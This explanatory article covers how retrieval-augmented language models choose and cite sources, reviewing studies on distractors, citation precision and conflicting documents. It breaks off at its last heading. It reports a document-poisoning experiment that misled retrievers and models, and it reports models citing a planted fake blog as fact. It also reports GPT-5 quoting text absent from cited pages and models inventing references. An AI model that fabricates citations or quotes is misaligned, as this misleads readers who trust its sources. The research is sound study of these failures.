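# How language models choose which retrieved documents to cite: relevance, informativeness and irrelevant sources

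## What do relevance and informativeness mean when a model chooses its sources?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model uses them as input to answer a question. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write by predicting the next word. Public services such as ChatGPT with search and Perplexity work this way, as do many systems that companies run over their own files. The answers usually carry citations, which are numbered marks or links to the documents behind a statement.

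Search rarely returns only useful documents. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts check the passages that a RAG system retrieved for 200 medical questions, and the experts judged only 22% of the top 16 passages relevant. The model therefore has to choose among documents, and it may do so based on how well a document matches the question, what information it supplies, or something shallower, such as the words it shares with the question. Testing these possibilities requires careful definitions, because researchers use "relevant" to mean several different things.

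### From search to citation

A user might ask a RAG system, "When did the Forth Bridge open?" The Forth Bridge, a railway bridge near Edinburgh, opened on 4 March 1890. The system handles such a question in four steps (search, ranking, answer, citation) and can select or drop a document at each step.

The search step compares the question with a large collection of documents. Older systems match words. BM25, the standard formula, scores a document by the question words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Newer systems use dense retrieval, which turns the question and each document into lists of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the question's. Dense retrieval should in principle match meaning even where the words differ. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight retrieval models on 250 pairs of documents. One document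 in each pair contained the answer, surrounded by unrelated sentences, while the other repeated the name from the question but lacked the answer. The best model preferred the document with the answer in 8% of pairs. The researchers built the pairs to combine several known weaknesses, so this result is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of everyday search performance.

Word matching is also still useful. In *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark of search for AI research agents, the word-matching method BM25 consistently beat dense retrieval on documents that averaged about 13,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Dense retrieval had done better on another benchmark, where the documents were half as long and the answers were mostly near the top.

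In the ranking step, many systems run a second, slower model called a reranker over the candidates and keep the top few. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) found that the irrelevant passages in the top five were more likely to mislead a language model after reranking than before. The paper's explanation is that an irrelevant passage ranks this high only when the search system wrongly scores it as relevant, and language models tend to misjudge the same passages.

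The surviving documents, the instructions and the question all go into the context, the text the model reads before answering. The model can draw on one document, several, or none.

A document can reach a model's context and still go uncited. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 logged answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Across all the models in the logs, 30% of answers had no citations. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found no citations in 7.2% of 112,000 responses from ten newer systems. The drop probably reflects some real change, though the two samples cover different models and questions.

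### Two senses of "relevant"

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search, distinguished kinds of relevance long before language models existed. Saracevic (2007), in a review of thirty years of this work, describes relevance as a relation between two things, such as a document and a question, along some property. These properties include topicality, or whether the document is about the subject of the question, and utility, or whether it is useful. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, trace this distinction to a 1971 paper by William Cooper. They explain that search engineers mostly optimised for topical relevance in the decades that followed because people can label it fairly easily, whereas usefulness depends on the searcher's task and situation.

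RAG makes usefulness easier to measure, because the immediate reader is now a model. A researcher can put the question to the model with and without a document and compare the answers. Informativeness, in this sense, is how much a document contributes to answering the question correctly. For a document d, a simple version is:

informativeness of d = P(correct answer | question and d) − P(correct answer | question alone)

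Unlike topical relevance, this quantity can be negative, because a misleading document lowers the chance of a correct answer. It also varies with the model and with what else is in the context, while a document's topic stays the same. A model that can already produce the date from its training gains little from a page that states it, and a second page with the same date adds almost nothing to the first.

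*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to the whole context, calling it sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. In the paper's example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering "What country does Ali live in?" because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

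The plausible answer need not be true. Joren and colleagues deliberately allowed this because a system in everyday use has no answer key to check against. A page with a false opening date can therefore make a context sufficient even though the page's informativeness is negative.

### Five documents about one bridge

Suppose the search step returns five short documents for the Forth Bridge question. The table scores each document separately, assuming the model does not already have the date. The last column shows how many of the question's three main words (Forth, bridge, open) appear in the document, counting "opened" as "open".

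| Document | Text | Topical relevance | Informativeness | Shared words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date page | The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890. | High | High | 3 |
| Description | The Forth Bridge, open only to rail traffic, is a steel cantilever bridge 2,467 metres long. | High | None | 3 |
| Road-bridge page | The Forth Road Bridge opened in 1964. | Partial | None, or negative if the model adopts the date | 3 |
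| Card-game page | In the card game bridge, the dealer has the first chance to open the bidding. | None | None | 2 |
| French page | Le pont du Forth a été inauguré le 4 mars 1890. | High | High | 1 |

Ranking by shared words does not distinguish the date page from the description or the road-bridge page, and it places the card game above the French page. Topical relevance rules out the card game but ties the description with the date page. Only informativeness picks out the two documents that answer the question, the date page and the French page. The French page scores high only when considered on its own, because it repeats what the date page says.

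We learn very little from a model's preference for the date page over the card-game page, because every column in the table favours the date page. A much better experiment is to compare the description with the French page. Topical relevance does not favour either one, but a model that chooses by information should pick the French page, and a model that chooses by shared words should pick the description.

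The context as a whole is sufficient, because the names tell the two bridges apart. Without the date page and the French page it would be insufficient, and the best response would be to decline to answer. Joren and colleagues found that models often gave a wrong answer instead when the context was insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Some of that drop is an improvement, since accuracy also rose overall.

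Whether the description counts as relevant also depends on a study's definition. It is topically relevant, but Amiraz and colleagues would label it irrelevant because they require a relevant passage to contain at least part of the correct answer. So would Kim and colleagues, whose experts asked whether a passage supported at least one statement that a good answer must include. Strauss and colleagues would count it as relevant if it appeared in a system's search log, because they assume the provider has already filtered the log. A finding that models "cite irrelevant sources" could therefore mean that they cite pages on the wrong topic, such as card games, or that they cite good descriptions of the right bridge that don't contain the answer.

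### Distractors and surface cues

A distractor is a document in the context that does not help answer the question. Some distractors are unrelated to the question, like the card-game page, and others are on topic but do not contain the answer. Amiraz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which related passages degraded answers and random ones did not. To measure how distracting a passage is, they gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is one minus the probability of that output.

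They also used a language model to write four types of distractor:

- **Related topic:** for "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", a passage with the birth date of Lincoln's son Robert. The road-bridge page is a distractor of this type.
- **Hypothetical:** a passage that places the question in a different situation, where the answer would be different.
- **Negation:** a passage that mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it, such as "It is a common misconception that the Forth Bridge opened in 1964."
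- **Modal statement:** a wrong answer with a hedge, such as "The Forth Bridge may have opened in 1889."

Of these, the hedged wrong answers distracted models most on average, and the related-topic passages distracted them least. So the road-bridge page is probably a fairly mild distractor, and a page that speculates about the correct bridge would distract a model more.

Distractors lower accuracy even when the correct answer is available. When the researchers placed a strong distractor (an effect above 0.8) beside a passage containing the answer, the accuracy of seven open models fell by roughly 6 to 11 percentage points. Weak distractors (below 0.2) lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. With strong distractors, the accuracy of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, fell by about 6 points.

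A model may pick a distractor over a helpful document because it relies on surface cues, which are features that can be detected without understanding what a document says. These cues include shared words, language, position in the context and an author's name. The retrieval models that Fayyaz and colleagues tested also favoured short documents and documents that mentioned the key fact early.

The French page is at a disadvantage because of its language. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) kept a set of documents in English, translated only the one that supported a given statement, and checked whether models still cited it. Llama-3.3 70B cited the correct document 85.9% of the time when it was in English and 77.4% when it was in French. The translations came from Google Translate, so translation errors may explain part of the gap.

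Surface cues are often decent guides. Joren and colleagues tried a crude check that counts a context as sufficient if the correct answer appears anywhere in it as a string of text. The check agreed with human labels in 81% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 93% for the best language model they tried. Because cues and content usually point to the same document, only cases where they conflict can show which of them a model follows.

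### What counts as choosing a document

Suppose the model writes "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890", which agrees with the date page and the French page, but cites the description. Which document it chose depends on whether "chose" refers to the document it cited, the documents its answer agrees with, or the document that influenced its answer. The date page might have influenced the answer, or no document might have, if the model produced the date from its training.

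Researchers measure these outcomes in different ways. They compare the answer with each document to see which one it agrees with, but this works well only when the documents disagree. (The date page and the French page give the same date, so an answer with that date agrees with both.) They read the citation to see which document the model cited. Influence is harder to establish because they have to remove or alter a document and see whether the output changes.

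Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term "citation faithfulness" only for citations where the document both supports the statement and influenced it. They give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model can answer "Berlin" from its training and then look for a document to cite. If it picks one that states the fact, the citation is correct even though the document played no part in the answer. It may also pick a page about Berlin's nightlife just because the page contains the word "Berlin".

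A result about what influences a model's answers may not apply to what it cites, and vice versa. Amiraz and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they added a distractor, so the distractor clearly influenced the answers, but they did not examine citations. Ki and colleagues supplied a finished statement and had the model fill in only the citation number, so their results concern citation and leave open what would have influenced the statement.

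### Why the choice matters

Readers take a citation as a sign of support, whether or not it is one. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations. A reader who never opens the link cannot tell the date page from the description.

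Anyone can publish a page that looks relevant. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described spending 20 minutes on an article for his personal website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, based on a nonexistent championship, and the trick worked in less than 24 hours, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool... He Succeeded* (2026). ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews all cited the invented facts as true, according to *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

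Germain's page was on topic, shared words with the question, and made the context sufficient because it contained a complete and plausible answer. It probably had little competition, since few other pages would have covered the subject. Of the measures above, it would have scored low only on informativeness, which can't be computed without knowing the right answer in advance.

Fayyaz and colleagues produced a similar failure under controlled conditions. They added a false answer to documents that repeated the name from the question, and the retrieval models preferred these poisoned documents to the ones with the true answer in every case. GPT-4o models given a poisoned document answered less accurately than they did with no document, with a 34% drop in performance.

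## How often do models cite documents that do not help, and which ones?

To count unhelpful citations, researchers label each document in the context as relevant or irrelevant and compare the labels with the model's citations. They usually report two numbers:

citation precision = citations to relevant documents ÷ all citations

citation recall = relevant documents cited ÷ relevant documents in the context

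Two of the five Forth Bridge documents, the date page and the French page, answer the question. A model that cites the date page and the description has precision and recall of 1/2. If it cites all five documents, its recall rises to 1 and its precision falls to 2/5. If it cites only the date page, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, although the reader loses nothing, because the French page gives the same date.

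A correct citation can also lower precision, because a document's label depends only on whether the document answers the question. For example, if the model adds that the bridge is 2,467 metres long and cites the description, the citation lowers precision even though the description supports the statement.

Models can often raise recall by citing more, at the expense of precision. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), AI tools wrote reviews based on 102 articles, 18 of them substantial. Claude cited 79 articles, including all 18, while Codex cited 27, including 13. If only the substantial articles count as relevant, Claude had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.23, barely above the 0.18 it would have had by citing all 102. Codex had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.48. Of the two reviewers who ranked the results, one put Claude first and the other put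 Codex first.

### Relevant, random and similar-looking documents

Penzkofer and Baumann (2024), in *Evaluating and Fine-Tuning Retrieval-Augmented Language Models to Generate Text With Accurate Citations*, measured precision and recall with a test called RAGE. They gave each model questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Each question came with one to three relevant documents, three random documents and three that only looked relevant. They instructed the model to use only these documents and to cite them. For comparison, they scored a program that cited one to three documents at random.

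| Model | Precision | Recall | Different documents cited | Words per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.83 | 42 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.40 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.17 | 46 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.88 | 78 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.63 | 68 |
| Random citing | 0.14 | 0.19 | 1.47 | – |

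These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Every model did much better than random citing, but roughly one in five of GPT-4's citations and nearly three in five of LLaMA 2 7B's were to documents without the "relevant" label.

The weaker models also tended to write longer answers and cite more documents, which probably lowered their scores. Citing at random scored 0.14, as expected if one document in seven is relevant, so most questions probably had only one relevant document and a second citation was usually an error.

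Some of these errors may be sound citations. Penzkofer and Baumann used dense retrieval to find documents that looked relevant, taking those closest to each question and leaving out any already labelled relevant. They did not check whether the remaining documents contained the answer. Some probably did, because Wikipedia often repeats a fact on several pages.

An example answer in the paper shows another way this can happen. Asked when Hollywood became the centre of the film industry, Mistral 7B cited two documents for a date in the early 1900s. It then added that by the 1920s Hollywood made the most films and had the highest annual grosses, citing a document about American cinema. According to that document, the American industry has had higher grosses than any other country's since the 1920s, so it supports at least part of the added sentence. RAGE would still have counted the citation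 as an error if the document lacked the "relevant" label.

The same problem affects a follow-up experiment in which Penzkofer and Baumann varied the mixture of distractors for five open models. The task was much harder when all six distractors looked relevant than when all six were random. The models may have mistaken on-topic documents for ones that contained the answer, but relevant-looking distractors are also more likely to include an unlabelled document with the answer. Citing that document would lower measured precision even though the model had made no mistake.

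### Citations under expert review

Kim and colleagues had better labels because medical experts read the passages. The experts also traced each reference in the answers of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to the retrieved passages it came from. Precision was 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for Llama, and recall was 0.49 and 0.28, respectively. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant and 1.8 relevant passages per answer, and Llama cited 1.6 irrelevant and 1.2 relevant.

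GPT-4o's precision is about half of what the older GPT-4 scored in RAGE. The medical test was harder in at least one way: 31% of the questions had no relevant passage among the 16 retrieved, so citing any of them was an error. If GPT-4o cited as many passages on those questions as on the others, its precision on the others would have been about 0.60. But difficulty can't explain the whole gap. Since 22% of the passages were relevant, GPT-4o's precision was about twice what random citing would have produced, while GPT-4's in RAGE was nearly six times the random score.

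Llama's slightly higher precision is misleading because the calculation leaves out references that the model supplied itself. These accounted for 38% of Llama's references and 10% of GPT-4o's. The researchers could not verify 77% of Llama's self-supplied references, many of which had invented titles, authors or publishers. When self-supplied references are included, relevant passages account for about 37% of GPT-4o's references and 27% of Llama's.

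The experts were also strict, counting a passage as relevant only if it supported a statement that a good answer must include. A passage that supported a true side remark would count as irrelevant, just as the description of the Forth Bridge does when a model cites it for the bridge's length. So the 2.6 irrelevant passages per GPT-4o answer probably include some that support the sentences that cite them.

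The relevant passages that models fail to cite may matter as much as the irrelevant ones they cite. When GPT-4o cited a passage supporting a required statement, its answers covered the statement more often than without retrieval (71.7% against 68.2%). When the search found such a passage but GPT-4o did not cite it, its answers covered the statement less often than without retrieval (60.6% against 65.3%). The researchers suggest that other passages may have distracted the model.

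### Which distractors do the most harm

In the medical study, retrieved documents sometimes distracted the models. For the question "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama described the character. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models correctly gave the length of the illness without documents, but gave the length of the flu season with them. GPT-4o at first judged a hormone level of 28 ng/mL to be normal, but changed its answer when given a passage that put the upper limit at 25, which did not apply to the patient's situation.

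The comic-book passages share little with the question except a name, while the hormone passage is about the right test and contains a number that the model can use. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of relatedness more systematically in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*. They gave models ten documents at a time, either all highly related to the question, all weakly related, or all random. The highly related documents came from the top of the search results and the weakly related ones were a random sample of the rest of the top 100; neither kind contained the answer. The random documents came from anywhere in Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly.

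| Model | No documents | Random | Weakly related | Highly related | Containing the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 34.6 | 34.4 | 24.4 | 21.6 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT | 33.4 | 24.8 | 18.4 | 16.2 | 50.0 |
| Davinci-003 | 27.2 | 23.0 | 11.8 | 10.2 | 50.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 48.6 |
| Mistral | 11.2 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 47.8 |

All five models did worse with related documents than with random ones. Highly related documents generally hurt performance only a little more than weakly related ones, and for LLaMA 2 and Mistral they hurt it slightly less. Any document from the top 100 results is probably related enough to the question to mislead a model, and a closer match makes little difference.

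Random documents may do less harm because models can identify them as useless. Ren and colleagues also asked the models in advance whether they could answer from the documents. GPT-4 gave up on 71% of questions with random documents but only 39% with highly related ones, even though its answers were much worse with the latter.

None of these misleading sets contained the correct answer, so a model could get the question right only from its training. Related distractors also do more harm than random ones when the answer is present. *UNREAL* (2026) kept a passage with the answer in the context and found that adding retrieved distractors lowered scores more than adding the same number of random ones. The gap widened as the number of distractors grew.

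Closeness to the topic is only part of the explanation. In experiments by Amiraz and colleagues, hedged wrong answers distracted models more than passages on a related topic did. One example asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the context included the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. When a second passage mentioned a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the small model Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer. When the second passage instead described other Willie Nelson songs in other films, which is a related topic but doesn't suggest a wrong answer to the question, the model answered correctly.

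Another of their experiments fits this explanation. The researchers subtracted the list of numbers that dense retrieval uses for the correct answer from the list it uses for the question, so that the search would favour passages related to the question but unrelated to the answer. The passages it found were less distracting than those from an ordinary search. This is probably because moving the search away from the correct answer, such as a date, also moves it away from passages with other dates, which a model could mistake for the answer.

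Ordinary search often returns harmful distractors. In the same study, the top irrelevant passage from a search with reranking was more distracting than any passage written to distract for about half of the questions. Irrelevant passages near the top of the results also distracted models more than those lower down. The models largely agreed on which passages were distracting, but the size of the effect varied. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* had a distracting effect of 0.97 on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 0.04 on one with 70 billion.

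The number of confusing documents also matters. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of hard distractors in a context of fixed length and filled the rest with easier material, such as the repeated sentences "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Across models and datasets, accuracy did not fall in proportion to the share of hard distractors.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, give a mathematical argument for why numbers matter. In their simplified model, each item in the context receives a score, and the useful item gets enough weight only if every distractor scores below some threshold b. If the scores of N distractors are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, then

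P(all N distractors stay below b) = Φ(b/σ)^N

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. With a threshold of three standard deviations, this probability is 99% for 10 distractors and 67% for 300. To keep it constant, the useful item's lead has to grow roughly in line with √(2 log N). N includes only distractors that can compete with the useful item, so a thousand pages about gardening might do less damage than three about the wrong bridge. The researchers' measurements on two open models showed that real scores are not independent and normal, so the formula describes a tendency and can't predict actual error rates.

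One of their experiments tells us little about whether a small Gemma model can distinguish a good document from a nearly right one. They hid a secret code among 50 distractor sentences, sometimes including decoys that had the same wording as the true sentence but a different number. The model's accuracy fell from 100% with no decoys to 67% with one and 33% with two. But nothing in the wording showed which number was correct, and guessing would produce 50% with one decoy and 33% with two.

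### Correct answers with poor citations

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, reached a more cheerful conclusion. They gave 11 models 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 passages from Wikipedia, chosen by an ordinary search, and measured how often an answer was:

- at least as good with documents as without them
- at least as good with more documents as with fewer
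- equally good when the order of the documents changed

All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

These results are compatible with the damage that other researchers found. The searches in this study often returned the answer along with the distractors, whereas Ren and colleagues removed every document that contained it. The scoring is also lenient. A model that gets a question wrong without documents can't do worse with them, so it always counts as robust on that question, and a model that knew none of the answers would score 100% on the first measure.

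Mistral Large did worse with documents than without them on about 14% of the questions. Even a small loss of this kind can be serious for models that know a lot. If a model could answer 60% of the questions from its training, a 14-point loss would mean that documents made it fail on nearly a quarter of the questions it could already answer.

Some models are much less robust to irrelevant documents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that documents without the answer lowered the factual accuracy of a base model (one not yet trained to be an assistant) by 30 to 40% compared with no documents. After training on examples with irrelevant documents, the loss was 10%.

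Cao and colleagues scored only answers, but a model can give a robust answer with a poor citation. A model that learned the Forth Bridge's opening date in training can give the right date whatever the distractors contain, and still cite the description. Cao and colleagues would count the answer as a success, while Penzkofer and Baumann would count the citation as an error.

GPT-4o was among the most robust models on the Wikipedia questions, yet most of the passages it cited in the medical study were irrelevant. Its statements were 95.2% accurate when they cited irrelevant passages and 97.1% accurate when they cited relevant ones. The gap was larger for Llama, at 85.5% and 93.8%. GPT-4o probably knew many of these facts already, and some of the passages may have supported them despite being labeled irrelevant. Either way, a statement's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the passage it cites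 is useful.

### Tests of newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of RAGE with the flagship models of late 2026. The closest equivalent is another experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues, which tested three 2025 models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and the open model Gemma 3 12B). Each model received 300 short records about characters from well-known fiction and had to return an answer and the number of the record that contained it. For the question "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?", only one record contained the answer, Dragonstone. The other 299 were of one of four kinds: notes on unrelated objects, other facts from the same fictional world, identically worded records about other characters' castles, or identically worded records about characters with the same surname.

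GPT-4.1 cited the correct record every time. Claude did too, except with the identically worded records about other characters, where it was right in 32 of 36 attempts (88.9%). With so few errors there, it may be partly luck that the records with a shared surname caused none. About a third of Claude's calls failed for technical reasons, and the ones that succeeded may have been easier. Gemma's results were slightly worse than Claude's, but 96% of its calls failed, so they are only suggestive. GPT-4.1 gave three wrong answers while citing the correct record, so either the answer or the citation can be wrong when the other is right.

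These scores are far better than those in RAGE. Newer models are probably better at this, but the task was also easier. Every question had exactly one correct record, each record contained a single fact, and the models may already have known the stories.

Long documents are much harder. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models images of PDF pages and asked them to answer questions and mark the exact region of the page that supported each answer. Its strict score is the percentage of questions with both a good answer and good evidence.

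| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Good answer and good evidence (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

The answer score is an average grade and the strict score is a share of questions, so subtracting one from the other does not give an error rate. But three models with almost the same answer score differed greatly in the evidence they cited. Citations of the wrong page or the wrong part of a page accounted for 35 to 52% of the failures, and badly drawn boxes accounted for at most 5%.

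About a quarter of the questions came with several related documents, only one of which contained the answer. Gemini's strict score was higher on these questions than on those with a single document (79.7% versus 76.0%), while GPT-5.4's was lower (56.9% versus 61.7%). The two sets contain different questions, so this is weak evidence about the effect of distractors. But it suggests that much of the difficulty is finding the right place within a document, a problem that RAGE largely avoids by using short passages.

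The wrong page of the right document can be a very effective distractor. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) changed page numbers in legal citations and asked GPT-5 to check them. This task differs from choosing a source but requires a similar judgement. In one case, the researchers replaced the correct page of a court opinion, 364, with 371, a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it by quoting a sentence that does not appear on that page. In about two-thirds of the altered citations that it missed, GPT-5 likewise wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that is not there.

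## When on-topic sources disagree, does relevance or information content decide?

Most of the distractors described so far contain no answer, but on a contested question, many of the retrieved documents contain answers that conflict. Conflicts also occur in everyday searches. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) found conflicting information in Google's top ten results for 25% of realistic, unambiguous questions. The conflicting pages may all be on topic, so a model that must give a single answer needs some other basis for choosing among them.

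Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tried to find that reason. They concluded that models rely heavily on how relevant a page is to the question and largely ignore features that matter to people, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. They also concluded that models treat a page's informational content as largely unimportant, but their experiments don't really test this.

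### A contest between two paragraphs

To build the ConflictingQA dataset, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as "Is aspartame linked to cancer?", on subjects from oncology to folklore. They turned each question into an affirmative and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and took the top 20 results for each. Two language models labelled the answer each page supported, and the researchers dropped irrelevant pages and pages on which the labels differed. From each remaining page, they kept the 512-token passage that a dense retrieval model scored as closest to the question, if the score was high enough. This left 238 questions and 2,208 passages for the analysis of LLaMA-2 Chat.

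In each trial, a model received one Yes paragraph and one No paragraph. The prompt told it to use only the information in them and to answer only "Yes" or "No". A paragraph's win-rate is the share of trials in which the answer agrees with it. For a Yes paragraph p and a question q:

WR(p, q) = E[1 if f(p, p′, q) = "yes", otherwise 0]

Here f is the model's answer, p′ is an opposing paragraph that argues for No, and E averages over all opposing paragraphs and both orders of presentation.

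Suppose a paragraph that links aspartame to cancer is paired with each of five paragraphs that deny the link. The model sees each pair in both orders, so it gives ten answers, and if seven of them are "Yes", the paragraph has a win-rate of 0.7. A model that always gave the answer supported by the first paragraph would give every paragraph a win-rate of 0.5, so a paragraph can't win through its position alone. The researchers used only paragraphs that they had paired with at least five different opposing paragraphs.

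A general tendency to answer "Yes" is a bigger problem because it raises the win rate of every Yes paragraph. The researchers therefore balanced the data for the correlations below so that each answer to a question had equal numbers of convincing and unconvincing paragraphs.

They also asked the models to rate a paragraph's credibility from one to five. These ratings correlated only weakly with the win-rates, so a model's rating of a paragraph is a poor guide to whether its answer will follow that paragraph.

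### What the winning paragraphs had in common

Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models (LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM). They compared win-rates with six properties of the paragraphs.

The best predictor of win-rate was embedding similarity, which dense retrieval uses to measure how close a text is to the question. It correlated strongly with win-rate for every model except GPT-4. The length of the longest run of words that a paragraph shared with the question correlated with it more weakly. Readability and the number of different words did not correlate with win-rate. Positive sentiment and perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a language model) had small effects that varied between models.

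GPT-4 may be an exception only because its balanced dataset was small, with 38 paragraphs compared with 242 to 334 for the other models. With 38 data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Even a strong correlation does not establish the cause. Paragraphs that are close to the question probably also tend to answer it more directly, and the model might be responding to that directness instead.

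### Ten edits and a control

To test for causes, the researchers edited the Yes paragraphs and measured how the win-rates changed. They wrote some edits themselves and had Claude Instant make the others. Any edit changes a text slightly, so they used a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. The table describes seven of the ten edits. Its last column gives the average length of the longest phrase that the edited paragraph shared with the question.

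| Edit | Intended to change | What it did | Shared phrase (words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question prefix | Relevance | Put "The following text is about the question:" and the question at the start | 6.9 |
| Relevance rewrite | Relevance | Added keywords and emphasised the sentences that answer the question | 5.1 |
| Single sentence | Relevance | Added one sentence that makes the paragraph's answer obvious | 3.6 |
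| Keyword stuffing | Relevance | Added sentences with keywords related to the question | 2.5 |
| More information | Style | Added six sentences on the general topic but unrelated to the question | 2.5 |
| Science references | Style | Added references to scientific sources | 2.4 |
| Objective rewrite | Style | Made the text sound more objective | 2.2 |

The relevance edits raised win-rates substantially compared with the control. The style edits, which also included a more confident tone, more technical language and contact details for an invented author, had neutral or negative effects.

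The shared phrases can't explain all of this, because the longest one was about as long after keyword stuffing as after the "more information" edit. Keyword stuffing may, however, have added more of the question's words separately.

### What the edits tested

The "more information" edit did not test informativeness, because Claude Instant was told to add sentences that "should not influence the answer" one way or the other. On the Forth Bridge date page, for example, it could add a few facts about the bridge's paint. A model that chose documents by how much they helped to answer the question should ignore these sentences, so the lack of a benefit is not evidence that models disregard information.

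Some of the relevance edits, however, did add useful information. If the question is whether producing bottled water takes more water than the bottle holds, the single-sentence edit might add that producing one bottle "uses more water than the bottle contains". This is like adding "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" to the description of the bridge, which turns a distractor into an informative document. The relevance rewrite also emphasised the sentences that answer the question. If these edits raise a win-rate, the model may be responding to the closer match to the question, the clearer answer, or both.

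Wan and colleagues partly guarded against this. Before the experiment, they paired each paragraph with an empty website and dropped the paragraph if the tested model misread which side it was on. So the edits did not simply fix paragraphs that the model couldn't understand. But a model may read a paragraph correctly on its own and still be confused by another that contradicts it. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found signs of such confusion in newer models, using GroupQA, a larger dataset of the same kind with 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents. The models usually noticed that their documents conflicted, but their accuracy at matching a document to its side fell as low as about 76%.

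The question prefix is the best evidence for an effect of relevance alone, because it gives no reason to believe either answer. But the researchers added it only to Yes paragraphs. "Is aspartame linked to cancer?" is worded much like the claim that aspartame is linked to cancer, so repeating the question might push a model towards "Yes" whichever paragraph contains it. The control edit doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't mention the question. Adding the prefix to No paragraphs as well would have tested this. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how open-minded models are, avoided ConflictingQA for the related reason that its prompts may strongly bias the response.

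The study also compares only pages that are already on topic, and finds that models tend to follow those more similar to the question. It doesn't test whether a model would follow a closely matching page with no answer over a less similar page with a good one, because every paragraph in ConflictingQA supported an answer.

The researchers also could not have measured informativeness directly, because many of their questions have no agreed correct answer. Some of the conflicts are not real disagreements. For "Are coral snakes found in Africa?", one page described Old World coral snakes, which live there, and another described American ones. Both pages could be accurate, and a good response would point out the ambiguity instead of choosing between them.

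Finally, the models gave one-word answers without citations, so the results concern answers, not citations. Asking a model which page influenced its answer is also unreliable. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one to check. The model named the right document for 26% of 200 questions.

Differences in what each study measured may also explain an apparent contradiction with other research. *MillStone* contrasts Wan and colleagues' result with Aggarwal and colleagues' finding that adding statistics and quotations helps a page in search results written by language models. According to Wan and colleagues, that research measured how much of a page's text appears in a long answer. A page could supply a statistic to an answer that reaches the opposite conclusion from the page's own.

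### Similar wording and complete passages

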